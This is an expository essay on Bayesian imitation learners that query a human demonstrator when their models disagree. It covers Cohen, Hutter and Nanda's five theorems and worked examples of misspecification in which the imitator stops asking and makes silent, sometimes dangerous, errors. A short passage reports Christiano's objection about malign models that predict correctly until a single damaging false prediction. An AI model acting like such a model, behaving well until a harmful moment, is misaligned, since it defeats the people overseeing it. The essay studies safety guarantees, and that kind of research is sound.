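# Deferring to the demonstrator when none of the imitator's models is right

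## Imitators that ask when unsure, and the assumption behind them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *imitator*, learns to act by observing a *demonstrator*, which may be a person or an existing policy. In the simplest setup, the demonstrator supplies a batch of examples, and the imitator acts alone once training ends. Other imitators can still turn to the demonstrator after they start acting. At each decision, such an imitator either acts by itself or makes a *query*, which means that the demonstrator chooses the action, that action takes effect, and the imitator records it as data. The imitator queries often at first and, ideally, less and less as it collects data.

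Suppose a program accepts or declines meeting requests on behalf of an office manager. It uses a *model class*, a set of candidate descriptions of how the manager decides. Here the class has two models. Under the 80% model, she accepts any given request with probability 0.8, and under the 20% model, with probability 0.2. The *prior* is the weight on each model before any data, here one half each. The *posterior* is the weight after the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to what she did, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. A single acceptance raises the weight on the 80% model from 0.5 to 0.8. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in that model's favour by 4 and each decline divides them by 4, so a lead of three acceptances makes the odds 64 to 1.

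One more quantity comes up constantly. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with a distribution Q when the true one is P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)], summed over the actions a.

If the manager accepts 80% of requests and the program predicts with the 20% model, the loss is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or about 0.83 per decision. Evidence against the 20% model accumulates at the same average rate. After ten decisions, eight of them acceptances, the log-odds against that model are about 8.3, or odds of 4,096 to 1.

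### Two ways of being unsure

The program may be unable to predict the next answer because the manager herself is variable, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for clients with a taste for variety. She goes by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices, but an imitator can learn them. The program may also not yet know which model is right, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain that more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and that a better model can also reduce epistemic uncertainty.

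A standard calculation separates the two. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a decline as 0, the variance of the program's prediction is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their predictions. At the start of the example, the variance within is 0.16 and the variance between is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Once acceptances outnumber declines by three, the variance within is still 0.16, but the variance between has shrunk to about 0.005.

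Only the second term is a reason to ask. If the program has learned that the manager accepts 80% of such requests at random, it can imitate her by accepting at random with the same probability. Asking her would take up her time and teach the program nothing. A program that asked whenever the outcome was hard to predict would never stop asking a demonstrator who chooses at random.

### From agreement to truth

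The natural rule, then, is a *disagreement trigger*, under which the imitator queries the demonstrator when plausible models give different predictions. Cohen and colleagues built their Bayesian imitator on a version of this rule. It resembles "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must predict accurately or signal that it cannot. Suppose the meeting program counts a model as plausible while its posterior weight is at least 5%, and queries whenever two plausible models differ by more than ten percentage points on some action. It begins by querying on every request. Once acceptances lead declines by three, or the reverse, the losing model has a weight of 1/65, about 1.5%. Only one plausible model is left, so the queries stop. If the manager really does accept 80% of requests at random, this takes about five queries on average.

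The argument for trusting the program after that assumes that the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible models. If the plausible models all make nearly the same prediction, then the true description makes nearly that prediction too, since it is one of them.

The first supposition has two parts. The true description must be in the model class, an assumption that learning theorists call *realizability*. It must also stay above the cutoff, which an unlucky run of answers can prevent. For example, if a manager accepts 20% of requests, there is a 1/65 chance that her acceptances will outnumber her declines by three before the reverse happens, and this program will then discard the true model. Under realizability, a lower cutoff can keep this risk small, but the program then needs more queries.

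The first part has no comparable protection. When plausible models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not the truth is in the class. But their agreement shows that they are right only if the truth is among them, because otherwise they could all be wrong in the same way.

Suppose that on one working day in ten the manager has to fetch her son from school. On those days she accepts 10% of requests, and on all others 90%. The program receives the requests but isn't told about the school run. Averaged over all days she accepts 82%, so if requests from the two kinds of day arrive mixed at random, the 80% model seems to fit very well. Its KL divergence from that average is 0.0013 per decision, against 0.89 for the 20% model. The program again stops asking after about five queries, and about 99 times in 100 it settles on the 80% model. On a school-run day it then accepts eight requests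 in ten where the manager would have accepted one. These are *unqueried errors*, actions that the program chooses without a query and that the demonstrator would take much less often or not at all. The discarded 20% model fits school-run days much better, with a divergence of 0.04 against 1.15 for the 80% model.

Adding more models of the same kind does not help. If the program has ninety-nine of them, one for each acceptance rate from 1% to 99%, then with enough data the remaining models will have rates close to 82%, and their predictions will differ less than before.

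Misspecification, the failure of realizability, also makes it harder to separate uncertainty about the model from randomness. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the spread among models leaves out any error the models share, because comparing them with one another doesn't compare them with the truth, and that some of this shared error ends up in the estimate of randomness. Much the same thing happens in the school run. Given what the manager knows, the variance of her answer is 0.09 on either kind of day, but the program estimates it at 0.16 and reports next to no uncertainty about the model. The program treats the effect of the omitted feature as noise, and it has good reason not to ask about noise.

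### Why people fall outside the model class

Cohen and colleagues concede that some mismatch between a person and a computational model of that person will always remain, so even a well-chosen class of models would not contain the demonstrator exactly. There are at least three separate reasons to agree with them.

The first is limited computation. In theory, a class can contain every program that computes a policy, with prior weights that shrink as the programs get longer, but no real machine can run an imitator that uses such a class. Cohen and colleagues note that restricting the class to programs that run in linear time makes their imitator computable, but then nothing ensures that a person's decisions follow such a program. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues more generally that an agent that is part of the world cannot hold an exact model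 of all of it, since the model would have to include the agent itself. A bigger computer does not obviously help, and *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which the constraint applies to an agent of any capacity. An office manager is much smaller than the world, but her decisions can depend on almost any part of it, such as a rumour about a merger or the tone of the last phone call.

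In practice, the model classes are far smaller than these arguments allow. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person wants from what she does, mostly assumes that people choose optimally or deviate from the optimum in one of a few simple random ways. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the models in use. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, addresses the same difficulty by requiring only a partial description of the truth.) Jiménez and colleagues accept that large neural networks can approximate almost any function of their inputs, but argue that finite data and the methods used to prevent overfitting still systematically bias the networks' predictions.

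The second reason is that no network can use an input it never receives. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, mention that a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures human drivers exchange at intersections. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the driver hears car horns, but the dataset holds only what a camera recorded. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline staff who set prices knowing about seasonal patterns and outside events that their records leave out. Such gaps often have ordinary causes, and *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists privacy rules, data pipelines whose features keep changing,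 and information that the expert had but nobody logged.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the resulting loss misspecification error, and stress that neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. That is true for a fixed class, but a richer class can sometimes recover part of what is missing. Shao and colleagues use one that lets the imitator's choice depend on the whole history so far. This would help if school-run days came in whole weeks, because a few declines in a row would reveal such a week, but it doesn't help if they fall at random and bring one request each, because the history then gives no information about whether today is one.

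The third reason is that people react to the machine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm and correct it when it was about to put a shape in the wrong place. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from a robot that failed often, and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to a robot that usually succeeded. The researchers had predicted the reverse of both results, which suggests that the right reaction would be hard to write into a model class in advance. The size of the effect may be different for queries, because they require an answer, whereas these participants chose when to step in.

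Working with a machine might also change the demonstrator's own abilities, but the evidence conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas in colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no change in unaided polyp detection.

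A demonstrator who reacts to the imitator is harder to model than one who is merely complicated. If the manager starts declining Monday requests because the program has been accepting too many of them, an accurate model of her has to include a model of the program, whose behavior depends on its models of her. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders can see the map and will build so as to prove it wrong, so that no map is correct. Game theorists face the same problem whenever players learn about one another. They call the missing property a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives some weight to how the others really behave. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs a large class with this property, where earlier work had found only small ones. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agents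 in that construction need unlimited processing power, so it does not solve the problem for a practical imitator. Cohen and colleagues avoid the issue in their strongest results by assuming that the demonstrator and the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

### What the imitator may do instead

When no model is right, the program may stop asking while it is wrong, as it does with the school run. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* makes the general point that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false can hold beliefs that stay inaccurate forever. An imitator that learns only from queries also gets no more data after its last query. The manager could decline every request on school-run days for a year without the program receiving any data about it.

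The program may instead never stop asking. Suppose that the manager keeps her calendar half full by accepting every second request. The odds between the two models go to 4 to 1 after an acceptance, back to even after a decline, and so on. Both models stay plausible and their predictions differ by sixty percentage points, so the program queries every time. Her behaviour follows a simple rule, but neither model can represent it because neither has a memory. The program makes no unqueried errors, but it also saves her no work.

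The last possibility is that the program keeps switching between models. *Embedded World-Models* lists a posterior that oscillates for ever as one of the things that can go wrong without realizability. This can happen to an imitator only if data keep arriving when it doesn't ask for them, so suppose the manager marks what she would have done after each request. As her workload rises and falls, she accepts five requests, declines ten, accepts ten, declines ten, and so on. After the first five, the odds favour the 80% model by 1,024 to 1. After the next ten, they favour the 20% model by the same margin, and ten acceptances later they again favour the 80% model by 1,024 to 1. Each time she switches, the program handles three requests with the outdated model without asking, queries the next five, and then acts alone on the other model shortly before she switches again.

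## The Bayesian imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

The meeting program queried whenever two plausible models differed by more than ten percentage points. That threshold was arbitrary, and no theorem supported it. Cohen and colleagues replace it with a probability of querying and prove five theorems about the resulting imitator.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study an unusually hard setting. Earlier theory allowed the learner to restart after a mistake, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator never restarts, even in training, and the behavior of the demonstrator and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get guarantees in this setting, they assume realizability, with a finite or countable list of models that each have a positive prior weight.

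### One decision, step by step

Each time a choice comes up, the imitator goes through four steps.

1. It computes every model's posterior weight by Bayes' rule, counting only the steps on which the demonstrator acted. The imitator's own actions are no evidence about her.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and forms the *top set*. The nth model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n models. The cutoff α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more models.
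3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action, without asking, with exactly this probability.
4. If the models in the top set disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ min π(a), it queries, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Take the meeting program again, with α = 0.05. At the start both models are in the top set. The lowest probability of an acceptance is 0.2, from the 20% model, and the lowest probability of a decline is also 0.2, from the 80% model. The program therefore accepts the first request with probability 0.2, declines it with probability 0.2, and queries with probability 0.6. It may act before it has seen the manager decide anything, but it takes each action no more often than either model predicts. Once acceptances lead declines by three,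 the 20% model drops out as before, θ is zero, and the program accepts 80% of requests at random. If the manager does accept 80%, the program's roughly five queries are now spread over about eight requests.

An ordinary Bayesian would average the models rather than take the minimum, and would accept half of the first requests. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, in a new situation, the average leaves some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, because no data have ruled them out yet. Under the minimum rule, an action has probability zero if any model in the top set rules it out.

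### The travel agency

The travel agent from the previous section, who picks restaurants by intuition, comes from the paper's only worked example. She has three clients. For each recommendation she answers four yes/no questions: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and an Instagram-friendly look. For each client and each question, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of her therefore consists of twelve probabilities. This gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models, one of which describes her exactly.

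At each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16. If no client needs one, nothing happens. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one the client wants. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star therefore quits after a single recommendation without one.

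Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with 20 random seeds. It needed 487 queries per run, give or take 53, and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps call for a recommendation, so the agent had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations herself.

The very small α keeps the imitator cautious for a long time. At step 1,000 of one run, the model with the most posterior weight gave a probability of 0.22 to one combination of answers for the second client. The probability that the imitator chose that combination itself was only 0.11, because the top set still included a model that gave it 0.11, though that model had only about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

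### The five theorems

In what follows, w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and A is the number of available actions.

**Theorem 1** limits the querying. Summed over all time, the expected cubes of the query probability satisfy

E[Σ θ³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

A finite sum of cubes forces θ towards zero, but the number of queries can still be infinite. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar bound on squared disagreement for a learner that sees every choice the demonstrator makes. The imitator's bound uses the cube because it sees her choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, and this adds a third factor.

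**Theorem 2** concerns the event that the true demonstrator is in the top set at every step, which the authors call E:

P(E) ≥ 1 − α/w.

For the meeting program, with w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, this gives at least 90%. The actual figure is 64/65, or 98.5%.

**Theorem 3** states that the imitator converges to the demonstrator, given E. If the truth is in the top set, the lowest probability for an action cannot exceed the true one. The imitator therefore never overestimates an action, and its underestimates add up to exactly θ. The sum of the cubed errors then has nearly the same bound as in Theorem 1:

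E[Σ (total error)³ | E] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12) / (1 − α/w).

None of these three results would be worth much alone. An imitator could satisfy the first by never asking the demonstrator, and could match the demonstrator perfectly by always asking.

The last two theorems concern whole histories and assume that nobody reacts differently to an action because the imitator chose it. Both rest on the inequality that, given E, an action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always chose. At the start of the meeting example, with a manager who accepts 80% of requests, a request is declined with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is exactly 1.6 times her own rate of 0.2. As θ shrinks, the factor (1 + θ) approaches 1.

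**Theorem 4** bounds the KL divergence between what happens in t steps under the imitator and what would happen under the demonstrator, given E in both cases:

KL ≤ t^(2/3) · A^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3) / [α (1 − α/w)²] − ln(1 − α/w).

The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step goes to zero. The demonstrator's distribution is the second argument of the divergence, so the divergence is infinite if the imitator can cause something that the demonstrator never would. A finite divergence still allows events that only the demonstrator would cause.

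**Theorem 5**, which the authors call "Preserving Unlikeliness", is the one that matters for safety. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and let s stand for the bound in Theorem 1. Then

P(bad event and E) ≤ t² s / [ln(t² s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t² s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

The bound goes to zero as p does, though very slowly. A bound on the total risk must also include α/w, to cover the case in which the truth drops out of the top set. The guarantee is strongest for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the imitator never causes them either while E holds.

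These bounds are very loose. For the meeting program, Theorem 1 gives 960,000, while the true value of the sum is about 1.7. For the travel agency with equal prior weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative for a run of 32,768 steps. Theorem 5 is even looser. Over 100 requests in the meeting example, its bound falls below 1 only for events with p below about 10⁻⁹²⁰, and even an unbroken run of 100 declines has a probability of 10⁻⁷⁰ under the 80% model. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved, and that there may be stronger results they failed to find. So the theorems explain why the method works in the long run, but they don't account for the 487 queries.

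### The role of w and α

Theorem 2 is informative only if α is smaller than w, and Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude smaller. But halving α multiplies the bound on querying by eight, and because α has to be below w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The designers also have to estimate w without knowing which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues give no general guidance for doing so.

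The weight w is likely to be tiny, because a detailed description of a person is long and the prior favours short programs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the result. His example has N equally weighted models, one of which is right, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a different wrong model recommends against the correct action while the rest get it right. Every decision looks the same to the imitator, with one model disagreeing with the rest, so it has to query the demonstrator every time. The number of queries then grows like 1/w, whereas learning theorists usually hope for something like log(1/w).

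Cohen agreed and said that the bound he had proved was even worse, but he thought the example unrealistic. As long as each answer refutes a sizeable fraction of the wrong models, their number falls exponentially and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The published paper similarly suggests starting with a period of constant querying and treating the posterior at its end as a new and much larger w.

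Christiano objected that some wrong models might predict perfectly until a moment when one false prediction could do great damage, so early data would not rule them out. If one of these models is 100 bits shorter than the right one, he argued, about 2¹⁰⁰ variants of it should also be shorter than the right one. Another commenter sketched a rule for demonstrators who never choose at random, in which the number of queries depends mainly on the ratio of the malign models' total weight to w. Christiano accepted the sketch but doubted that the ratio was small. He also suspected that improving the dependence on w would require dropping the realizability assumption.

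### Where the proofs use the truth

The factor 1/w comes from a property of mixtures. A mixture averages the models' predictions using their prior weights. Since the truth is one of the models, with weight w, the mixture gives every sequence of choices at least w times its true probability. Its log-likelihood is therefore at most ln(1/w) below the truth's, however long the sequence. With two equally weighted models, one of them true, the gap is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The proof of Theorem 1 applies the same inequality to the highest-ranked models alone, which is valid because the leading model's term is at least as large as the truth's.

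With the school run, there is no such ceiling. The manager knows what day it is, but neither model takes the day into account, so the average of the two models has a loss of about 0.15 per decision relative to her true policy. The total loss is about 15 after a hundred decisions, and it keeps growing.

Theorem 2 has a different proof, which tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. In the meeting example, this inverse starts at 2. If the manager accepts 80% of requests, then after one query the inverse is 1.25 if she accepted and 5 if she declined, so its average is still 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. For the true model's weight to fall below 0.05, the inverse has to rise above 20, which is ten times its starting value. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can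 a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare such a quantity to a share price. If the odds of a tenfold rise were better than one in ten, buying the share and waiting would make money on average. They also show that the bound is tight, so no general argument can improve it.

The average stays at 2 because the manager's probabilities appear both in how often she gives each answer and in Bayes' rule, and they cancel. If she accepts 70% of requests instead, neither model is right, and the average becomes 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.375. The quantity now rises on average, so the argument fails.

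If the true demonstrator is not in the class, w is zero. The bounds in Theorems 1, 4 and 5 contain 24/w, so they become infinite. Theorem 3 has the same problem, and the guaranteed probability in Theorem 2 falls to minus infinity. No choice of α helps, because α would have to be negative.

### An empty bound is not a failure

The imitator does not necessarily do badly when w is zero. The manager who accepts 70% is outside the class, yet the 80% model drops out before its rival only about 7% of the time, and a smaller α would lower that figure. In the other 93% of cases, the program ends up accepting 80% of requests where she would have accepted 70%, which is harmless for most purposes. Nothing in the theorems distinguishes this manager from the one with the school run, although the program serves the first fairly well and makes serious errors without querying the second.

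A bound can also be uninformative when the truth is in the class, as in an experiment by Bengio and colleagues. An agent chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and too high a reward sets off an explosion. A guardrail estimates the risk of each option using the most pessimistic theory in a top set of the same kind. With 1,024 equally weighted strings, the estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true risk with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the measured frequency was far above this guarantee.

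The guardrail's good record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options whose true probability of an explosion was one half, so that record came from the less dangerous options.

### The best-approximation conjecture

Cohen and colleagues name the need for a good α and the assumption that the model class contains the truth as main weaknesses of their results. They concede that this assumption, called realizability, is infeasible in many contexts. They had sounded more confident in their announcement, where they argued that an imitator escapes the usual difficulty of modelling a world that contains the modeller because it can be bigger than the demonstrator. Making the imitator bigger addresses the shortage of computation, but it doesn't supply an input that the imitator never receives.

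The case where some model comes close to the demonstrator is outside the paper's scope. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda conjecture that if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the class gives certain bad events a low probability, the imitator plausibly will too.

Half of an argument for this is already in place. While a model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability of taking an action cannot exceed that model's, whether or not the model is right. If the best approximation gives some disastrous action a probability of one in a million, the imitator takes that action without querying with at most that probability, for as long as the best approximation stays in the top set. The argument still lacks a reason to expect it to stay there, because Theorem 2 provides one only for the true model. It also lacks a limit on querying. If the manager accepted exactly every second request the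 program passed to her, the program would go on querying with probability 0.6 forever, because neither model would drop out.

The conjecture also depends on what "best" means. If it means the closest model in KL divergence on the data the program receives, the best approximation to the manager with the school run is the 80% model, which does not assign a low probability to a wrong acceptance on a school-run day. The conjecture then offers no protection, even if it is true. The 20% model would have held the program back, but it is no longer in the top set.

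There is no known proof or refutation of the conjecture, although a recent one may have been overlooked. Several later papers address related questions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses the imitator to restrain a second program that pursues rewards, and again assumes that the truth is in the class. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. Their negative result shows that some assumption about the demonstrator is necessary, but it does not refute the conjecture, which assumes that a good approximation is available. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025)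 also assumes that the mentor's policy is in the class.

Other work drops realizability but studies a different question. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues allow an expert outside the policy class, but only in fixed-length episodes that restart. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) bounds how much reward a student loses when it cannot represent its expert, if the expert's preferences align well enough with the reward. A bound on average reward can hold even when a rare disaster becomes many times more likely, and the conjecture is about rare disasters.

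A remark by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a partial answer. They note that when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no theory is right, the posterior weight should concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The conjecture depends on models keeping their posterior weight in this way, but an imitator's data do not meet the condition. Its past actions help determine which situations it encounters, and it sees the demonstrator's choice only in those where its models disagreed.

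## The same imitator with a demonstrator outside its model class

The travel agency example is small enough that we can work out by hand what the imitator does when none of its models describes the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues did not run this case. The figures below come from applying their published rules, with their cutoff α = 10⁻¹⁴, to two altered versions of the agent.

For one client and one question, whether the restaurant should have unfamiliar local specialties, the imitator has three models of the agent, under which she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Her first "no" eliminates the third. After that, each yes doubles the odds of the 2/3 model over the 1/3 model and each no halves them, so if yes answers lead by k, the odds are 2ᵏ to 1. The less likely model leaves the top set when its weight falls below 10⁻¹⁴, or odds of about 100 trillion to 1 against it. This first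 happens at a lead of 47, since 2⁴⁷ is about 141 trillion. Until then, the imitator says yes on its own, says no on its own, or queries the agent, each with probability 1/3, so it gets an answer from her about once every three decisions.

If the agent does say yes 2/3 of the time, the lead grows by 1/3 per answer on average and the queries stop after about 141 answers. This is consistent with the published simulation, which made 487 queries for three clients, or about 162 each. The number should be somewhat higher than 141 because each query gets answers to all four questions about a client, and querying continues until the slowest of the four is settled. At step 1,000 of the run shown in the paper, the leads for one client were 44, 50, 78 and 46.

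### Variant A: a mild mismatch

Suppose the demonstrator says yes 60% of the time. The 2/3 model's lead over the 1/3 model now grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per answer on average, so the queries stop after about 235 answers, give or take 75, which takes roughly 700 decisions. From then on, the imitator says yes 2/3 of the time, about seven percentage points too often. The chance that the 1/3 model ends up ahead instead is about five in a billion.

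This error is harmless for most purposes, but it never shrinks. The divergence per step stays at about 0.0095, whereas it would go to zero if Theorem 4 applied. Under the paper's rule for when clients quit, a client who wants 60% and compares it with 2/3 would quit after about 490 recommendations from the imitator alone.

The imitator asks more questions in Variant A than when one of its models is right because the agent's answers are closer to evenly split, so the lead grows slowly. It isn't responding to the poor fit. If the agent said yes 75% of the time, she would fit the 2/3 model less well than in Variant A, yet the queries would stop after about 94 answers.

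### Variant B: an omitted feature

Now suppose that on 1% of nights the client brings a guest with a dangerous food allergy. The agent never recommends unfamiliar specialties on those nights, and she recommends them 2/3 of the time on all others. The request mentions the guest, but the models' predictions depend only on which client is asking.

The demonstrator says yes 0.99 × 2/3 = 66% of the time. The lead grows by 0.32 per answer, and the queries stop after about 147 answers, or 440 decisions. That is only six more answers than if the 2/3 model were right, and the number varies by about 35 from run to run. Afterwards the imitator says yes on two allergy nights out of three without asking, which is one dangerous recommendation in every 150 decisions.

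The agent's refusals do little to prevent this. In about a quarter of runs, no query falls on an allergy night before the queries stop, so the imitator never sees her refuse because of an allergy. When it does see such a refusal, it treats the refusal like any other "no", and the next "yes" cancels it.

The dangerous recommendations also begin before the queries stop. Once the always-yes model is gone, both remaining models give "yes" a probability of at least 1/3, so the imitator says yes by itself on a third of allergy nights while it is still querying. A smaller α doesn't change this and delays the end of the queries only a little. With α = 10⁻²⁸, they stop after about 294 answers instead of 147.

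| | 2/3 model correct | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's overall rate of yes | 66.7% | 60% | 66% |
| Growth of the lead per answer | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Answers before queries stop | 141 | 235 | 147 |
| Imitator's rate of yes afterwards | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| KL divergence of the 2/3 model, per decision | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.0110 |
| Largest error on any kind of night | 0 | 7 points | 67 points |

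The KL divergence is nearly the same for both variants, because it averages over all nights and the allergy nights are rare. If we compared only the overall rates of yes answers, Variant B would even look like the better fit, with a divergence of 0.0001. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) measures misspecification by the largest gap between the truth and the best model in any situation. By that measure, Variant B is ten times worse than Variant A. But computing the gap requires knowing how the demonstrator behaves in every situation, which is what the imitator is trying to learn.

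The two kinds of mismatch can produce the same data. If the guest came on 10% of nights instead of 1%, the agent's overall rate would be 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%, exactly as in Variant A. The posterior would then behave the same way, and the queries would stop after the same 235 answers on average. A rule that uses only the weights of these models therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though the imitator would choose local specialties slightly too often in Variant A and would endanger the guest on two visits out of three in the case with the more frequent guest.

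### The theorem and the conjecture

If the true model always stayed in the top set, Theorem 5 would rule out the imitator saying "yes" on an allergy night, because the demonstrator never does. In Variant B, the imitator has an over 99% chance of doing so at least once in the first 1,000 decisions. This does not contradict the theorem, because the true model is outside the imitator's model class and so is never in the top set.

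A richer class would restore the guarantee if its models could take the guest into account. But suppose the request did not mention the guest. A model that says yes 66% of the time would then describe the agent's recorded choices perfectly, so adding it to the class would satisfy realizability. The guarantee would still fail, because Theorem 5 also assumes that the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. When the agent says yes, nobody at the table has the allergy, but when the imitator says yes, there is a 1% chance that somebody does. An omitted feature can therefore break realizability if the record contains it, or the assumption about the surroundings if the record does not.

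As with the school run, the best-approximation conjecture doesn't help with Variant B, because the closest model makes the same error. This time a different definition of "closest" would not help much, since even the most cautious model in the class outputs yes on one allergy night in three.

### Why the silence lasts

At a lead of 47, only one model remains in the top set, so the probability of a query is exactly zero. Without queries there are no new answers to change the posterior, so the same model remains alone in the top set forever. Complaints from clients would become part of the history, but they would not move weight between models because they are not choices by the agent.

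Suppose the client marries the guest. The agent would now say no every night, but the imitator goes on saying yes two nights out of three. One more answer from the agent would reduce the lead to 46, which would return the 1/3 model to the top set and restart the queries. With four questions per client, some leads are larger by the time the last question is settled. A lead of 78, for example, would need 32 refusals in a row to fall to 46.

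The freeze doesn't cause the error in Variant B. If the agent went on answering and the guest still came on 1% of nights, the 2/3 model's lead would keep growing by 0.32 per answer, so more data of the same kind would only make the imitator more confident. But once the imitator stops asking, it no longer leaves any night's choice to the agent, and it can't learn from her answers whether her behaviour has changed.

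Other learners with wrong models don't get stuck in quite this way. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker with two wrong models who picks one at random according to its posterior weight, takes the action it recommends, and learns from the reward. If each model fits the data from its own recommended action better than its rival does, the posterior settles on one of them, possibly the one that recommends the worse action. If each fits those data worse than its rival, the decision maker switches between them forever. Either way, new data arrive at every step and a wrong model survives only if they favour it, whereas the imitator's last model isn't tested this way.

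### The general result

The drift towards the 2/3 model is an instance of an old theorem. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of models even if none of them is right. These are the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version with a rate. If C is a closed set of models that contains none of the closest ones, its posterior weight after t observations shrinks roughly like

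e^(−ρt), where ρ = (smallest KL divergence in C) − (smallest KL divergence in the whole class).

In Variant B, the gap ρ between the 1/3 model and the 2/3 model is 0.222. At that rate, the weight of the 1/3 model falls to 10⁻¹⁴ after about 145 answers. The direct count gave 147 because the lead can only be a whole number.

This version of the theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The parameters must form a closed and bounded set, and the prior density must stay above some positive number on that set. The probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters, and every model's average log-likelihood loss must be finite. For two models that both give every answer positive probability, it is enough that each has a positive prior weight.

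The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. The log-odds between two models are a sum with one term per observation, and the average term approaches the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the truth. If that difference is not zero, the odds grow exponentially in favour of the closer model.

But the posterior reflects only this difference, not the size of the two divergences. Suppose an imitator has just two models, under which the agent says yes 1% and 2% of the time, while she actually says yes 60% of the time. Both models are badly wrong, but each yes doubles the odds in favour of the 2% model, and after about 78 answers the 1% model has left the top set. This imitator stops asking sooner than the one in the example with a correct model, and then says yes 2% of the time.

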